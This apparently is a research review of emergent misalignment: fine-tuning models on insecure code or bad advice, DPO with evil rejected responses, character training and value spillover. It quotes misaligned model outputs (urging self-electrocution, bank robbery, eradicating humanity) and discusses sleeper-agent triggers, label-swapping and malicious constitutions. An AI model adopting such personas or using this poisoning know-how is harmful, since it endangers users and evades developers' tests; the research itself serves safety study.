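Leteno and colleagues give the same warning about misuse as Emelin and colleagues, and advise developers to check that training data contains no such examples. Taken literally, this advice would rule out all contrastive moral fine-tuning, including their own runs in the moral direction.

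### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write bad code can also make it behave badly in areas unrelated to code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws and did not mention them to the user. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that, when given prompts unrelated to programming, the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and called for the eradication of humanity.

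This effect is called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues also trained a control model on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes, and it did not become broadly misaligned. The flawed code alone therefore can't explain the effect. The difference seems to come from what the answers implied about the assistant, which deceived its users in one dataset and helped them in the other.

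*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to bad advice. The OpenAI researchers generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, with correct and incorrect answers. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after imitating the incorrect answers in any one field, but not after imitating the correct ones. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a user asked a model trained on bad car advice for ten ways to make money quickly. Its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

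Wang and colleagues also produced misalignment without imitation, by training o3-mini, a reasoning model, through reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. RLHF would therefore probably offer little protection if the reward model had learned from swapped labels to score evil highly.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) measured both conduct and likelihood in models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice. On prompts outside the training subject, 27 to 35 percent of their answers were misaligned. Each model's likelihoods had shifted towards the misaligned answer in nine of ten held-out pairs of fixed answers. A model can therefore shift towards the misaligned answer on nearly every pair and still answer acceptably most of the time. This is another reason not to read Leteno and colleagues' near-total preference as near-total misconduct.

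### How much bad text causes it, and how much good text reverses it

Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in different proportions, keeping the total at 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared once 25 percent of the health answers were subtly wrong, or once 75 percent of the code examples were insecure. These thresholds come from a standard set of questions and may overstate how much bad data is safe. A feature inside the model that the researchers had linked to misalignment became substantially more active when only 5 percent of the examples were bad, before the questions revealed any change in behaviour.

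The misalignment seemed easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the GPT-4o model that had learned to write insecure code on secure code instead. Misalignment fell to almost nothing after 120 examples according to one of their figures and 200 according to another. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5 percent of answers misaligned after a similar amount of training, but the resulting model wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

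Later work suggests this recovery was less complete than it looked. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a GPT-4o model that was trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conduct. The model passed the usual tests almost perfectly, so a developer who tested only ordinary conversation would have missed the remaining misalignment. When the prompt included instructions resembling those for a coding task, a substantial share of the model's answers to two of the eight test questions were still misaligned.

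Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found another possible source of false reassurance. They trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. The model recovered within 40 safe examples and then resisted further training on risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again. Preference pairs have the same weakness if the virtuous answers tend to be longer than the evil ones.

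### An evil persona or similar prompts

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal state into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Of about two million features, they singled out ten that strongly influenced misalignment, several of them related to sarcasm. The strongest responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models made them behave better.

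They suggest that the model learns many characters in pretraining, some of them unpleasant. Strengthening an unpleasant character is an easy way to make bad car advice more likely, but that character also gives bad advice on other subjects, such as bank robbery. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) adds that training on bad advice weakens features associated with the ordinary helpful assistant. Restoring the most important of these features reduced misalignment to below 1 percent in every misaligned model tested.

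*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that narrow fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier alignment training. The weakened assistant features fit this explanation. But Wang and colleagues also repeated the bad-advice training on a version of GPT-4o that had never received safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Erosion can therefore be only part of the explanation.

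The most direct challenge to the persona account is *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, August 2026), which argues that a model misbehaves most on prompts that resemble its bad training data. Before fine-tuning, the researchers recorded each model's internal state on the training prompts and on 822 prompts from real users, and used these to calculate how far each user prompt lay from the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, another model scored how evil the answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance and evil score averaged −0.73, so answers tended to be less evil when the prompt was less like the training data.

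A test that changed only the format of the data supported their view. When they rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, or insecure code as advice, misalignment fell by about half on average. They then tested models that had only been told to be evil. These models gave more evil answers overall, but with almost no average correlation with distance, which suggests that fine-tuning does something different from switching on an evil character.

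The average of −0.73 probably overstates how well one could predict the answer to a single prompt, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores within groups of up to 20 prompts at similar distances and reported the layer of each network that gave the best result. The average difference between fine-tuning and the evil instruction also doesn't hold for every model. In OLMo, one of the four, the instruction produced a correlation of −0.66, practically the same as fine-tuning did.

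Both accounts could be partly right. Wang and colleagues changed a feature and saw the behaviour change, which is good evidence that the feature matters. Similarity helps to predict where the behaviour will appear. A persona that becomes active mainly on familiar kinds of prompts would produce both results. It would also explain why the GPT-4o model retrained on 10,000 good examples misbehaved when the prompt looked like a coding task. The evidence gives much less support to the idea that the model's character changes completely and to the same degree in every conversation.

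A prompt can be "familiar" without sharing the training data's subject. Askin (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found that misalignment spreads more to prompts that share the training data's task than to those that share its field. Training on bad medical advice might therefore affect a model's advice about money more than its summary of a medical article. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal state on the test prompts before fine-tuning could explain 20 to 50 percent of the variation in later alignment scores. They also caused misalignment by training on the lowest-voted human answers to chemistry questions, so the bad examples do not have to be written by a language model. The highest-voted answers caused some misalignment too, but less.

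### Which models are affected

In November 2026 Domingues and colleagues published a benchmark that measures emergent misalignment in the same way for every model. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of misbehaviour, leaving out questions on the subject of the training data. If a kind of misbehaviour appeared in a fraction $r$ of answers before fine-tuning and $r'$ afterwards, its score is

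$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

For example, a rise from 50 to 70 percent gives 0.4. The table shows the average over all eight kinds of misbehaviour, then the scores for deception and for answers that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

| Model | Average | Deception | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.176 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.080 |
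| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.036 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.035 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.024 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.053 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 |

Models trained on good answers to the same prompts scored near zero, so the bad answers caused the increases, not fine-tuning in general. Ministral-3-14B also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of ability, which may account for some of its poor score. The two newest models changed least, but Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method could not reach some of the parts that carry information between words, which may explain its result. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run.

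The weapons scores measure willingness to give a harmful answer, so they do not show that any model learned something new about weapons. The small increases are what one would expect if imitating bad advice mainly affects a model's disposition.

The benchmark also casts doubt on the usual test, which asks eight open-ended questions and reports one rate of misaligned answers. Across the eight models, training on the insecure-code dataset produced an average rate of zero on those questions but still increased discrimination by an average of 0.18.

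The effect is less widespread than the early demonstrations suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o, but when they repeated the training with different random seeds, only two of 12 open models became misaligned consistently. Misalignment usually appeared after a model had nearly finished learning the task, so stopping training earlier often prevented it. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible, but Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size.

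Changing the pretraining data doesn't seem to prevent this misalignment. *Alignment Pretraining* fine-tuned four models on bad medical, financial and sports advice. Each model had different pretraining data, which was filtered for one and included extra examples of well-behaved AI for another. All four became misaligned, whichever kind of advice they were fine-tuned on.

### Whether rejected evil text has the same effect

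All these demonstrations of emergent misalignment rewarded the model for bad answers or trained it to imitate them. They are not evidence that a model becomes evil when DPO makes the same answers less likely. If anything, the mathematics suggests the opposite. A small step of size $\eta$ that imitates a text $y$ changes the log-probability of another text $z$ by approximately

$$\eta\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\cdot\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x')$$

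where $x$ and $x'$ are the two prompts. If the product is positive, imitating $y$ also makes $z$ more likely. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) found that the gradients of insecure code resemble those of a misaligned model's harmful answers more than the gradients of secure code do. Rejecting the insecure code reverses the sign of the step, so it should make those harmful answers less likely as well. But this holds only for small steps, and over a full training run DPO can move probability to unintended responses, as it did when Razin and colleagues' models became less likely to refuse.

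A clean experiment would keep the chosen responses fixed and change only the rejected ones, perhaps using insecure code in one run and clumsy but secure code in another. Both models would then answer questions unrelated to programming. No one seems to have published such a test. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) describes training that makes insecure code less likely, but in models that had already learned to imitate it.

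The label swap in OLMo 2 is some indirect evidence. It reduced harmful answers more than removing the same pairs did, so the model was safer after training against those harmful responses than after training without them. But the swap also turned 30,000 rejected responses, many of them refusals, into chosen ones, which may account for the whole difference. Goodfire also measured only one kind of harmful behaviour.

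*Emergent Alignment* (Kolář, 2026) comes closest to a test of broad misalignment. Kolář fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on a code-hacking task modelled on the original experiment. During training, the model also judged whether its own answers were ethical. Any answer that failed became the rejected half of a DPO pair, with an ethical alternative as the chosen half. The model finished with an alignment score of 91 out of 100, compared with 85 without the DPO pairs, and learned the coding task about equally well. Kolář reports that training only on the good answers did not work. This suggests that the rejected answers helped, but the model trained without the pairs was only mildly misaligned, and Kolář did not test the rejected answers on their own.

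## Whether a learned preference for virtue carries over to new situations

A model could learn from Todd's pair to favour answering the phone, consideration towards parents, or consideration in general. A developer wants the last, because most users will ask about other situations. Researchers test which preference a model has learned by using prompts unlike its training data, but their tests measure different things. A model might claim to value honesty and pick the honest option in a written dilemma, yet mislead a user when it has a task to finish.

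Most of the experiments also used mild rejected responses, such as ordinary answers or slightly worse ones. They can show how far a preference spreads, but they are weak evidence about whether evil text helps it spread.

### Training a character against ordinary answers

Character training is fine-tuning meant to give a model a stable set of traits, usually from a written list of principles called a constitution. AI companies use it on their chatbots but disclose few details. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first full open version in *Open Character Training*. They wrote constitutions for 11 characters, including a sarcastic one, a loving one, one devoted to the flourishing of humanity and one that hides malice in helpful-sounding advice. Each constitution has about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".

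They trained three small chat models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) on each character, in two stages:

1. A larger model, the teacher, reads the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character. The model in training answers the same prompts without the constitution. DPO takes the teacher's answer as the chosen response and the model's own answer as the rejected one. The loss also includes a small imitation term for the chosen response, the kind of term that prevented the drop in refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiments.
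2. The model then writes about itself in character. It produces 10,000 answers to ten requests for self-reflection, such as one for a long encyclopedia-style biography, and 2,000 conversations between two copies of itself. SFT on these 12,000 transcripts completes the training.

The rejected response is therefore whatever Llama, Qwen or Gemma would have written anyway, which is usually polite and helpful, so training the loving character requires no evil text. For the malicious character, the chosen response is the harmful advice and the rejected one is the decent answer, so that training run resembles the experiments with swapped labels.

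To test whether the training affected more than the listed traits, Maiya and colleagues told each model to adopt one of two traits, such as pedantic or supportive, without revealing its choice. Another model then guessed the trait from the answer. Over 25,000 such answers and about 150 traits, the models trained on the loving and flourishing constitutions moved away from traits like arrogance, although the constitutions describe only desired behaviour. The three original models, each from a different company, ranked the traits rather differently, with an average correlation of 0.44. After training on the loving constitution, the correlation rose to 0.87, so the three models then had much the same preferences.

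A second test checked whether the trained model kept its character when the original model had given the first answer in the conversation. The user then wrote "Tell me more", and the trained model continued. A classifier predicted the character from the continuation. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | After DPO only | After DPO and self-reflection |
|---|---|---|
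| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

DPO produced most of the change, but the models returned to their old manner noticeably less often after the second stage, which uses no rejected text.

Both tests go further than asking a model to describe itself, but they mainly measure how it writes. In the published example, a user asked where to buy steroids, and every version of Llama 3.1 8B declined, so the training had changed only the style of the refusal. The loving version offered gentle suggestions, and the sarcastic one made a remark about Arnold Schwarzenegger.

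The malicious character affected the content of answers. Llama's score on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 67.4 to 53.9 percent, while Qwen's hardly changed. The malicious constitution calls for plausible but misleading advice, so Llama may have retained the knowledge to answer many of the questions it got wrong.

### Eleven characters on one another's tests

A character trained for one trait may also change in unintended ways. In *Side Effects of Character Training*, Kumar, Sutradhar and colleagues (2026) scored each of the 11 published versions of Qwen 2.5 7B against all 11 constitutions. The flourishing character appears as "goodness".

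They used a scoring method from *EigenBench* (2025), which had already confirmed that training on the loving constitution worked for Llama 3.1 8B. Two models answer the same moral dilemma, and a third compares the answers with a constitution and picks the one that fits better, or declares a tie. The models that answer don't see the constitution, and the judge doesn't know which models wrote the answers. From many such comparisons, the method estimates how much each model, as a judge, trusts each of the others. It then gives more weight to judges that are themselves highly trusted, and converts each model's final share of trust, $t_j$, into a rating on a scale borrowed from chess:

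$$\text{Elo}_j = 1500 + 400 \log_{10}(N t_j)$$

where $N$ is the number of models. A lead of 400 points means ten times as much trust. The table shows how far some of the characters rose above the original Qwen on their own constitutions.

| Character | Gain on its own constitution |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | +241 |
| Humour | +226 |
| Mathematical | +223 |
| Misalignment | +115 |
| Goodness | +15 |
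| Average of all 11 | +156 |

The average gain corresponds to about two and a half times the original model's share of trust, but the gain for goodness corresponds to only 9 percent more. Kumar and colleagues suggest that Qwen had little room to improve because its developers had already trained it to be helpful, honest and harmless. Training for any of the ten other characters, even the loving one, lowered Qwen's goodness score, and training for goodness made the model less loving.

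The sarcastic character was the most worrying, scoring +140 on misalignment, higher than the character trained to be misaligned. The original Qwen didn't score this high when the researchers only instructed it to be sarcastic, because the judges took the irony as an obvious act. After training, the harmful attitude was subtler and closer to what the misalignment constitution describes.

This result deserves some caution because it comes from the constitution on which the scoring method is least reliable. The method assumes that a model with more of a trait is a better judge of it, which is reasonable for kindness or mathematics. But for misalignment, it gives the most misaligned judge the most weight. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest weighting all judges equally for such constitutions. They also tested only one original model.

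Instructions had little effect on the loving character. In a smaller experiment with three characters and three instructions, the trained character accounted for 95 percent of the variation in loving scores, and the instruction for 5 percent. The instruction accounted for 57 percent of the variation in misalignment scores, and telling the misaligned character to be loving undid most of its bad behaviour. Evidence from the middle of training suggests that DPO caused both the benefit and the damage, since much of the gain in lovingness and a fall in goodness occurred during DPO.

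The rejected responses in this study contained no evil text, so the study is evidence about the side effects of preference training in general. The test measured written answers to invented dilemmas, which are closer to conduct than answers to a questionnaire but don't require the model to act.

### The same character in an email

*Character trained models can struggle to generalise* tested the published characters on work tasks. Each model received a task, a list of software tools and some background, and wrote an email as part of the job. The researchers ran Maiya and colleagues' classifier on the body of the email. The classifier's F1 score was between 0.86 and 0.94 in ordinary chat, depending on the model, but fell to between 0.29 and 0.55 on the emails.

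Character training still had some effect, since the untrained models scored close to chance (about 0.09). DPO alone raised the score to between 0.18 and 0.26, and the self-reflection stage added the rest of the gain.

Some of the fall may come from the test, because the classifier learned to recognise characters from chat answers and emails have their own conventions of greeting and tone. One commenter proposed asking for emails in ordinary chat, which would separate the effect of the email format from that of the task. A sarcastic assistant that writes a plain business email may also be showing good sense. The same fall would be harder to excuse for a moral trait such as honesty, which matters at least as much in an email the model actually sends as in a chat answer. The experiment excluded the malicious character, and it tested whether the prose of the loving and good characters was recognisable,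 not whether they acted well.

### One value at a time

A constitution combines about ten statements, so it is hard to trace a side effect to its cause. Two 2026 studies trained a separate model for each value.

In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) studied 15 values. Most were desirable, such as empathy, honesty and privacy, but they also included deception and violence. The researchers pooled four existing preference datasets, including PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, and had a model list the values each response expressed. For each value, they kept the pairs where only one response expressed it and labelled that response as preferred, swapping the original labels where necessary.

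The rejected answers were therefore a mixture of ones that had originally been preferred and ones that had originally been rejected. For honesty, 17,197 of the 31,483 pairs had swapped labels, so the model trained against the originally preferred answer in more than half of them. Some rejected answers from the safety datasets were presumably harmful, but the study didn't separate them from the rest. The sorting was also imperfect. Human annotators found violence in 99 percent of the chosen responses meant to express it, but found empathy in only 38 percent of those meant to express empathy, perhaps because they expect some empathy from any chatbot.

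The researchers tested eight models on requests for writing about 212 political issues. They compared the original model, the original model with an instruction to express the target value, a DPO-trained model, and a DPO-trained model with the instruction. The table shows how often the target value appeared, averaged over all 15 values.

| Model | Original | Instruction | DPO | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
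| Llama 3.1, base model | 1.4% | 1.2% | 8.8% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.1, chat model | 2.8% | 16.2% | 4.3% | 21.5% |
| Mistral, chat model | 2.8% | 42.9% | 4.5% | 48.8% |

DPO made a clear difference to the base model, which couldn't follow instructions well. In the chat models, DPO added little by itself, and most of the effect came from the instruction. The study's main results on safety and flattery come from models that had both, so they don't show what DPO does alone.

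With both, models trained for empathy, honesty or legality refused more of the roughly 500 harmful requests in AdvBench than the original models did, while those trained for violence or deception refused fewer. Surprisingly, training for creativity reduced refusals more than training for violence did. AdvBench tests conduct, at least within a chat, because the model either attempts the harmful task or doesn't. Arora and colleagues point out that the pairs for the positive values didn't all come from safety data, so some of the caution seems to have spread from other data. Instructing a model to be honest and law-abiding might produce much of the same effect without any training.

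Training on each of the 15 values also made the models more validating and more inclined to express empathy, which Arora and colleagues treat as a risk of flattery. Models trained for humour sometimes claimed to have a body. The paper cites earlier work by Ibrahim and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to sound warmer and found that they flattered users more and made more factual errors. Warmth is a virtue in most constitutions, so a model could carry both a preference for virtue and a vice into new situations.

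In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (October 2026), Liu, Bhatia and colleagues tried to predict such side effects before training. They started from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. Another group had already divided it into 211 principles, which Liu and colleagues reduced to 66 values. For 49 of these values, they found enough suitable preference pairs in existing datasets to train four base models with DPO, using 4,000 pairs per value. Before this, they gave every model basic instruction training, using data from which they had removed examples about these values.

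The study has no results for the values whose violation would be worst, because the reduction from 211 principles to 66 removed them. The method needs examples of both sides of a principle, so one filter dropped any principle whose opposite would be clearly harmful content that an ordinary model refuses to write, such as help with biological weapons. The rejected responses may still include some unpleasant text, since the pairs came from sources such as HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF.

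The test used 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions, and another model scored which value the trained model's action supported. Let $a$ be the average score for some value before training and $a'$ the average after the model trained on a different value. The spillover is

$$G = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a' \geq a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

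A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 gives a score of 0.5, because training closed half of the remaining gap to 1, and a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 gives −0.5. Each scenario sets two values against each other, and a model can't improve on one without losing on the other, so a negative score may reflect a change of priorities rather than worse conduct.

Training reliably strengthened the intended value. To predict the spillover onto the rest, Liu and colleagues first compared the written descriptions of the values. The similarity between two descriptions had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the spillover between the values, so it was almost useless. They then compared the model's internal activity when responses followed or violated each value, and the best methods of this kind reached 0.45. The highest possible figure was about 0.89, because similarity runs equally in both directions and spillover doesn't.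 (Training for honesty might make a model more fair without fairness making it more honest.)

A correlation of 0.45 accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the rankings. A developer could use the measure to decide which side effects to check first, but not as a substitute for checking. The researchers also trained Qwen-3-8B on 64 sets of six values, then inserted text into the conversation that went against the model's values. Models whose six values were more alike internally, by the same measure, were more likely to return to them, with a correlation of 0.43.

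### Rejecting a model's own unethical answers

Kolář's experiment is the only one of these DPO studies in which the rejected responses were unethical by design. The model trained on code hacking and against its own unethical answers at the same time, with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{DPO}}$$

so the moral part had a tenth of the weight of the code-hacking part. The test consisted of 24 harmless questions on other subjects, each asked 100 times, and another model scored the answers. The moral judgements came from a frozen copy of the model, so no stronger judge had to supervise the training. The wording of the ethical question made little difference. It could refer to Asimov's laws of robotics, a law-abiding reasonable person or what Jesus would do.

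Kolář compared the result with other methods on the same task, over five runs each.

| Method | Alignment score |
|---|---|
| DPO against the model's own unethical answers | 91 ± 0.7 |
| Steering the model's internal state | 90 ± 0.8 |
| Asking for the bad behaviour during training, then removing the request | 88 ± 0.2 |
| Revising answers according to a constitution | 87 ± 2.0 |
| Training the model to confess | 86 ± 1.5 |
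| None | 85 ± 2.1 |

Steering scored within a point of DPO, so using the evil examples may have had no advantage over changing the model's internal state directly. Kolář read answers that the judge had scored at 85 or 90 and found that the scores often reflected disagreement with answers no human would call misaligned. A gap between 85 and 91 could therefore be partly due to the judge's opinions.

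More strikingly, the method restored every copy of the model that Kolář took from different points in its slide towards misalignment. It failed on a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave badly only when a trigger appears in the prompt, if the trigger was absent, because the model then gave acceptable answers and there was nothing to reject. Once the trigger had brought out the bad behaviour, the method corrected it. A developer who supplies evil examples from outside the model has something to reject even without the trigger, which is one argument for ready-made rejected responses.

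### Virtue without a rejected half

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, found that fine-tuning on a narrow set of good examples alone produced much broader good behaviour, which they call emergent alignment. This suggests that virtue can spread to new situations without evil examples in the training data.

The researchers began with Mistral-7B, trained to follow instructions but not to refuse anything. More than 90 percent of its answers to the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard safety test, were unsafe. They wrote four constitutions. Three follow the main schools of moral philosophy: consequentialism, which judges actions by their outcomes; deontology, which judges them by duties and rules; and virtue ethics, which starts from good character. The fourth describes an assistant that is subordinate to humans.

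A larger model created the training data by criticising and rewriting harmful draft answers to harmful requests according to one of the constitutions. In one example, a user asks whether morning or night is the better time to steal from a convenience store. The draft discusses customer traffic and security cameras, while the rewritten answer calls the idea illegal and unwise and declines to help. SFT used only the request and the rewritten answer, so the model being trained never received the harmful draft.

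Each model trained on 500 safety examples and 500 ordinary helpful ones. The broad set of safety examples covered many kinds of harm. The narrow sets covered only harassment, with anything involving weapons removed, or only illegal acts, with anything involving misinformation removed. Every model trained on a narrow set became much safer across HarmBench and on the kind of harm missing from its training. The worst of them, the subordinate assistant trained on harassment, gave unsafe answers 56 percentage points less often than the original, but more than a third of its answers were still unsafe.

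HarmBench measures behavior, but it contains only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. A general habit of refusing could explain part of the improvement, although the 500 helpful examples should have limited that habit.

A second test measured the models' stated values by asking whether they would say each of 360 statements. Some were typical of a utilitarian (the best-known kind of consequentialist), and others of a deontologist, a virtue ethicist or someone who defers to authority. The consequentialist models agreed more with utilitarian statements and less with deontological ones, and the deontological models did the reverse, even after narrow training. So they had learned something more specific than "be good". The virtue-ethics result was harder to interpret because the original model already agreed with most of the virtue statements.

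The choice of philosophy also affected how well safety carried over to new situations. The virtuous model was the safest after broad training, but the consequentialist model was the safest after training on harassment alone. Among the narrowly trained models, the consequentialist one did worst on misinformation, although the three broadly trained models had been about equal. Del Pinal and colleagues argue that developers should test separately whether safety carries over, since performance on familiar requests doesn't show this.

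### When the model already leans towards virtue

Qwen's score for goodness barely rose in Kumar and colleagues' study, and Mistral agreed with virtue ethics before anyone trained it to. An and Du (2026) found a similar ceiling with reinforcement learning in *MoralReason*. In three separate runs, they trained the small model Qwen3-4B to decide moral dilemmas as a utilitarian, a deontologist or a virtue ethicist.

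Every dilemma offered two actions, and Claude Sonnet 4 labelled the one each school favoured by reasoning from that school's principles. In one dilemma, a soldier faces a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. The utilitarian label was to kill him, and the label for the other two schools was to refuse. The model trained on 119 dilemmas on which the schools disagreed. It earned 3 points for choosing the action its school favoured, lost 1 for choosing the other, and lost 3 if its decision was unclear. It could also earn up to 2 points for using the school's vocabulary. The test used 50 new dilemmas and didn't mention any school.

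For each school $f$, An and Du computed $s^f$, the proportion of its favoured actions that the model chose, and turned the three proportions into shares that add up to 1:

$$\tilde{s}^f = \frac{e^{s^f/\tau}}{\sum_{f'} e^{s^{f'}/\tau}}$$

| School | Before training | Best score when training for that school |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.207 | 0.964 |
| Deontology | 0.207 | 0.657 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.586 | 0.586 |

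Training for virtue ethics lowered the model's virtue score. An and Du suspect that the model's existing preference for virtue made further training ineffective. Reinforcement learning may still help develop good character, since Liu and colleagues cite work in which training on specific positive traits led to broadly good behaviour.

The formula exaggerates the model's initial preference for virtue. A small $\tau$ magnifies differences, and since the proportions lie between 0 and 1, the utilitarian result is possible only if $\tau$ is below about 0.24. That means virtue's initial lead in the model's actual choices was at most 25 percentage points. With two actions and three schools, at least two schools also agree on every dilemma, so it is hard to tell from a change in the shares whether decisions got better or worse. An and Du also used the test dilemmas to pick the best score during training,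 which inflates the two successes.

There was no evil text here either. The penalised actions were usually ones that another respectable school of ethics would recommend. The test measured the model's choices in written dilemmas and the reasoning behind them, but the model did not act on any of those choices.

These ceilings make it hard to judge moral fine-tuning by how much virtue it adds to a modern chat model. It may be better to test whether the virtue lasts when someone later tries to train it away.

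### Whether a trained character resists bad data

*Context Awareness* took Maiya and colleagues' 11 characters and fine-tuned each of them on bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports, the kind of data that causes emergent misalignment. Each model then answered eight general questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, 50 times for each kind of bad advice. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted those at 30 or below as critically misaligned. (One passage describes the set-up differently, with insecure code as the training data and the other subjects as the test.)

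The ordinary Qwen 2.5 7B gave critically misaligned answers 7.0 percent of the time. All 11 characters had lower rates, with humour lowest at 4.4 percent, followed by sycophancy at 4.8 percent. Even the character trained to be malicious gave such answers 6.0 percent of the time. Its difference from the ordinary model is 12 answers out of 1,200 and could easily be chance, but a lower rate for all 11 characters is less likely to be.

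On Llama 3.1 8B, the choice of character mattered far more. The good and loving characters gave no critically misaligned answers in 1,200 attempts. The sarcastic character gave them 17.2 percent of the time, although it had been slightly protective on Qwen. Together with Kumar and colleagues' result, this suggests that sarcasm is a trait to avoid, or at least to test separately on each model.

The researchers think character training teaches a model to tell a local task from a statement about who it is, so training on bad financial advice no longer changes its whole character. They didn't test a model with the same amount of extra training but no particular character, so they can't rule out that any additional fine-tuning on varied conversations would have protected Qwen. The perfect scores of the good and loving Llamas are better evidence that the content of the character matters. Those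 scores also contrast with the results in *Alignment Pretraining*, where adding examples of well-behaved AI to the pretraining data didn't prevent the same kind of misalignment.

All these characters were trained with ordinary answers as the rejected responses, so the protection didn't depend on evil examples. Most of the test questions are requests for opinions and advice, and they measure a model's statements more than its actions.

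The researchers also tried to write a constitution specifically for resistance. One version combined the goodness traits with statements about keeping training examples, user requests and stable values apart. With this version, 3.8 percent of answers were critically misaligned, the lowest rate on Qwen, but that is nine out of only about 240 answers. A constitution with only those statements did worse than no character training, at 7.9 percent overall and about 16 percent after the bad medical advice.

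## How much evil text the method needs

An evil response can teach a model facts it didn't know, and anyone who obtains the training data can swap the labels and train a model to prefer the evil responses. Developers therefore have good reason to use as little of this text as possible. How little they can use depends on what the contrast between good and bad responses contributes to training, and on how bad a rejected response has to be to help.

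### What a wider contrast changes

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed the opinions of four small Llama and Qwen models through SFT and then preference training. At intervals, each model answered 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or took no side on the topic, and the researchers treated the averages as the model's values. If $v_t(s)$ is the average probability of stance $s$ after $t$ training steps, the drift between two points in training is

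$$M_s = v_{t'}(s) - v_t(s)$$

SFT set most of the values, and it did so early. When Llama 3B imitated WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the average for neutral answers on immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak in the first 9 percent of training. Preference training on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF then changed much less. Across abortion, immigration and climate change, DPO shifted no stance by more than 0.13. (SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, raised support on climate change by 0.27, so the paper's description of the drift as "minimal to no" is a little generous.)

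Bhatia and colleagues blame the small value gap in standard pairs, meaning that the chosen and rejected responses express much the same values and differ mainly in style or tone. To test this, they had a larger model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a value and one opposing it. The table shows how much Llama 3B's support changed on the topic of immigration when the supporting answer was the chosen one.

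| Method | Change in support |
|---|---|
| PPO, a form of reinforcement learning common in RLHF | 0.00 |
| SimPO | 0.15 |
| DPO | 0.53 |

When the chosen answers opposed immigration, DPO moved the model towards opposition but did not make it the most common stance. The model had rarely opposed immigration after SFT, which probably limited the change. PPO's penalty for drifting from the reference model kept the model's values almost fixed, and weakening the penalty allowed larger changes.

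Two responses can disagree completely about a value without either being extreme. The pairs that moved Llama's support by 0.53 were opposing opinions, and an opinion about immigration contains no harmful procedure. A developer whose preference data hardly changes a model will want a wider value gap, but may not need to make the rejected response worse to get one, even though replacing a rude waiter with a poisoner, for example, is the easiest way.

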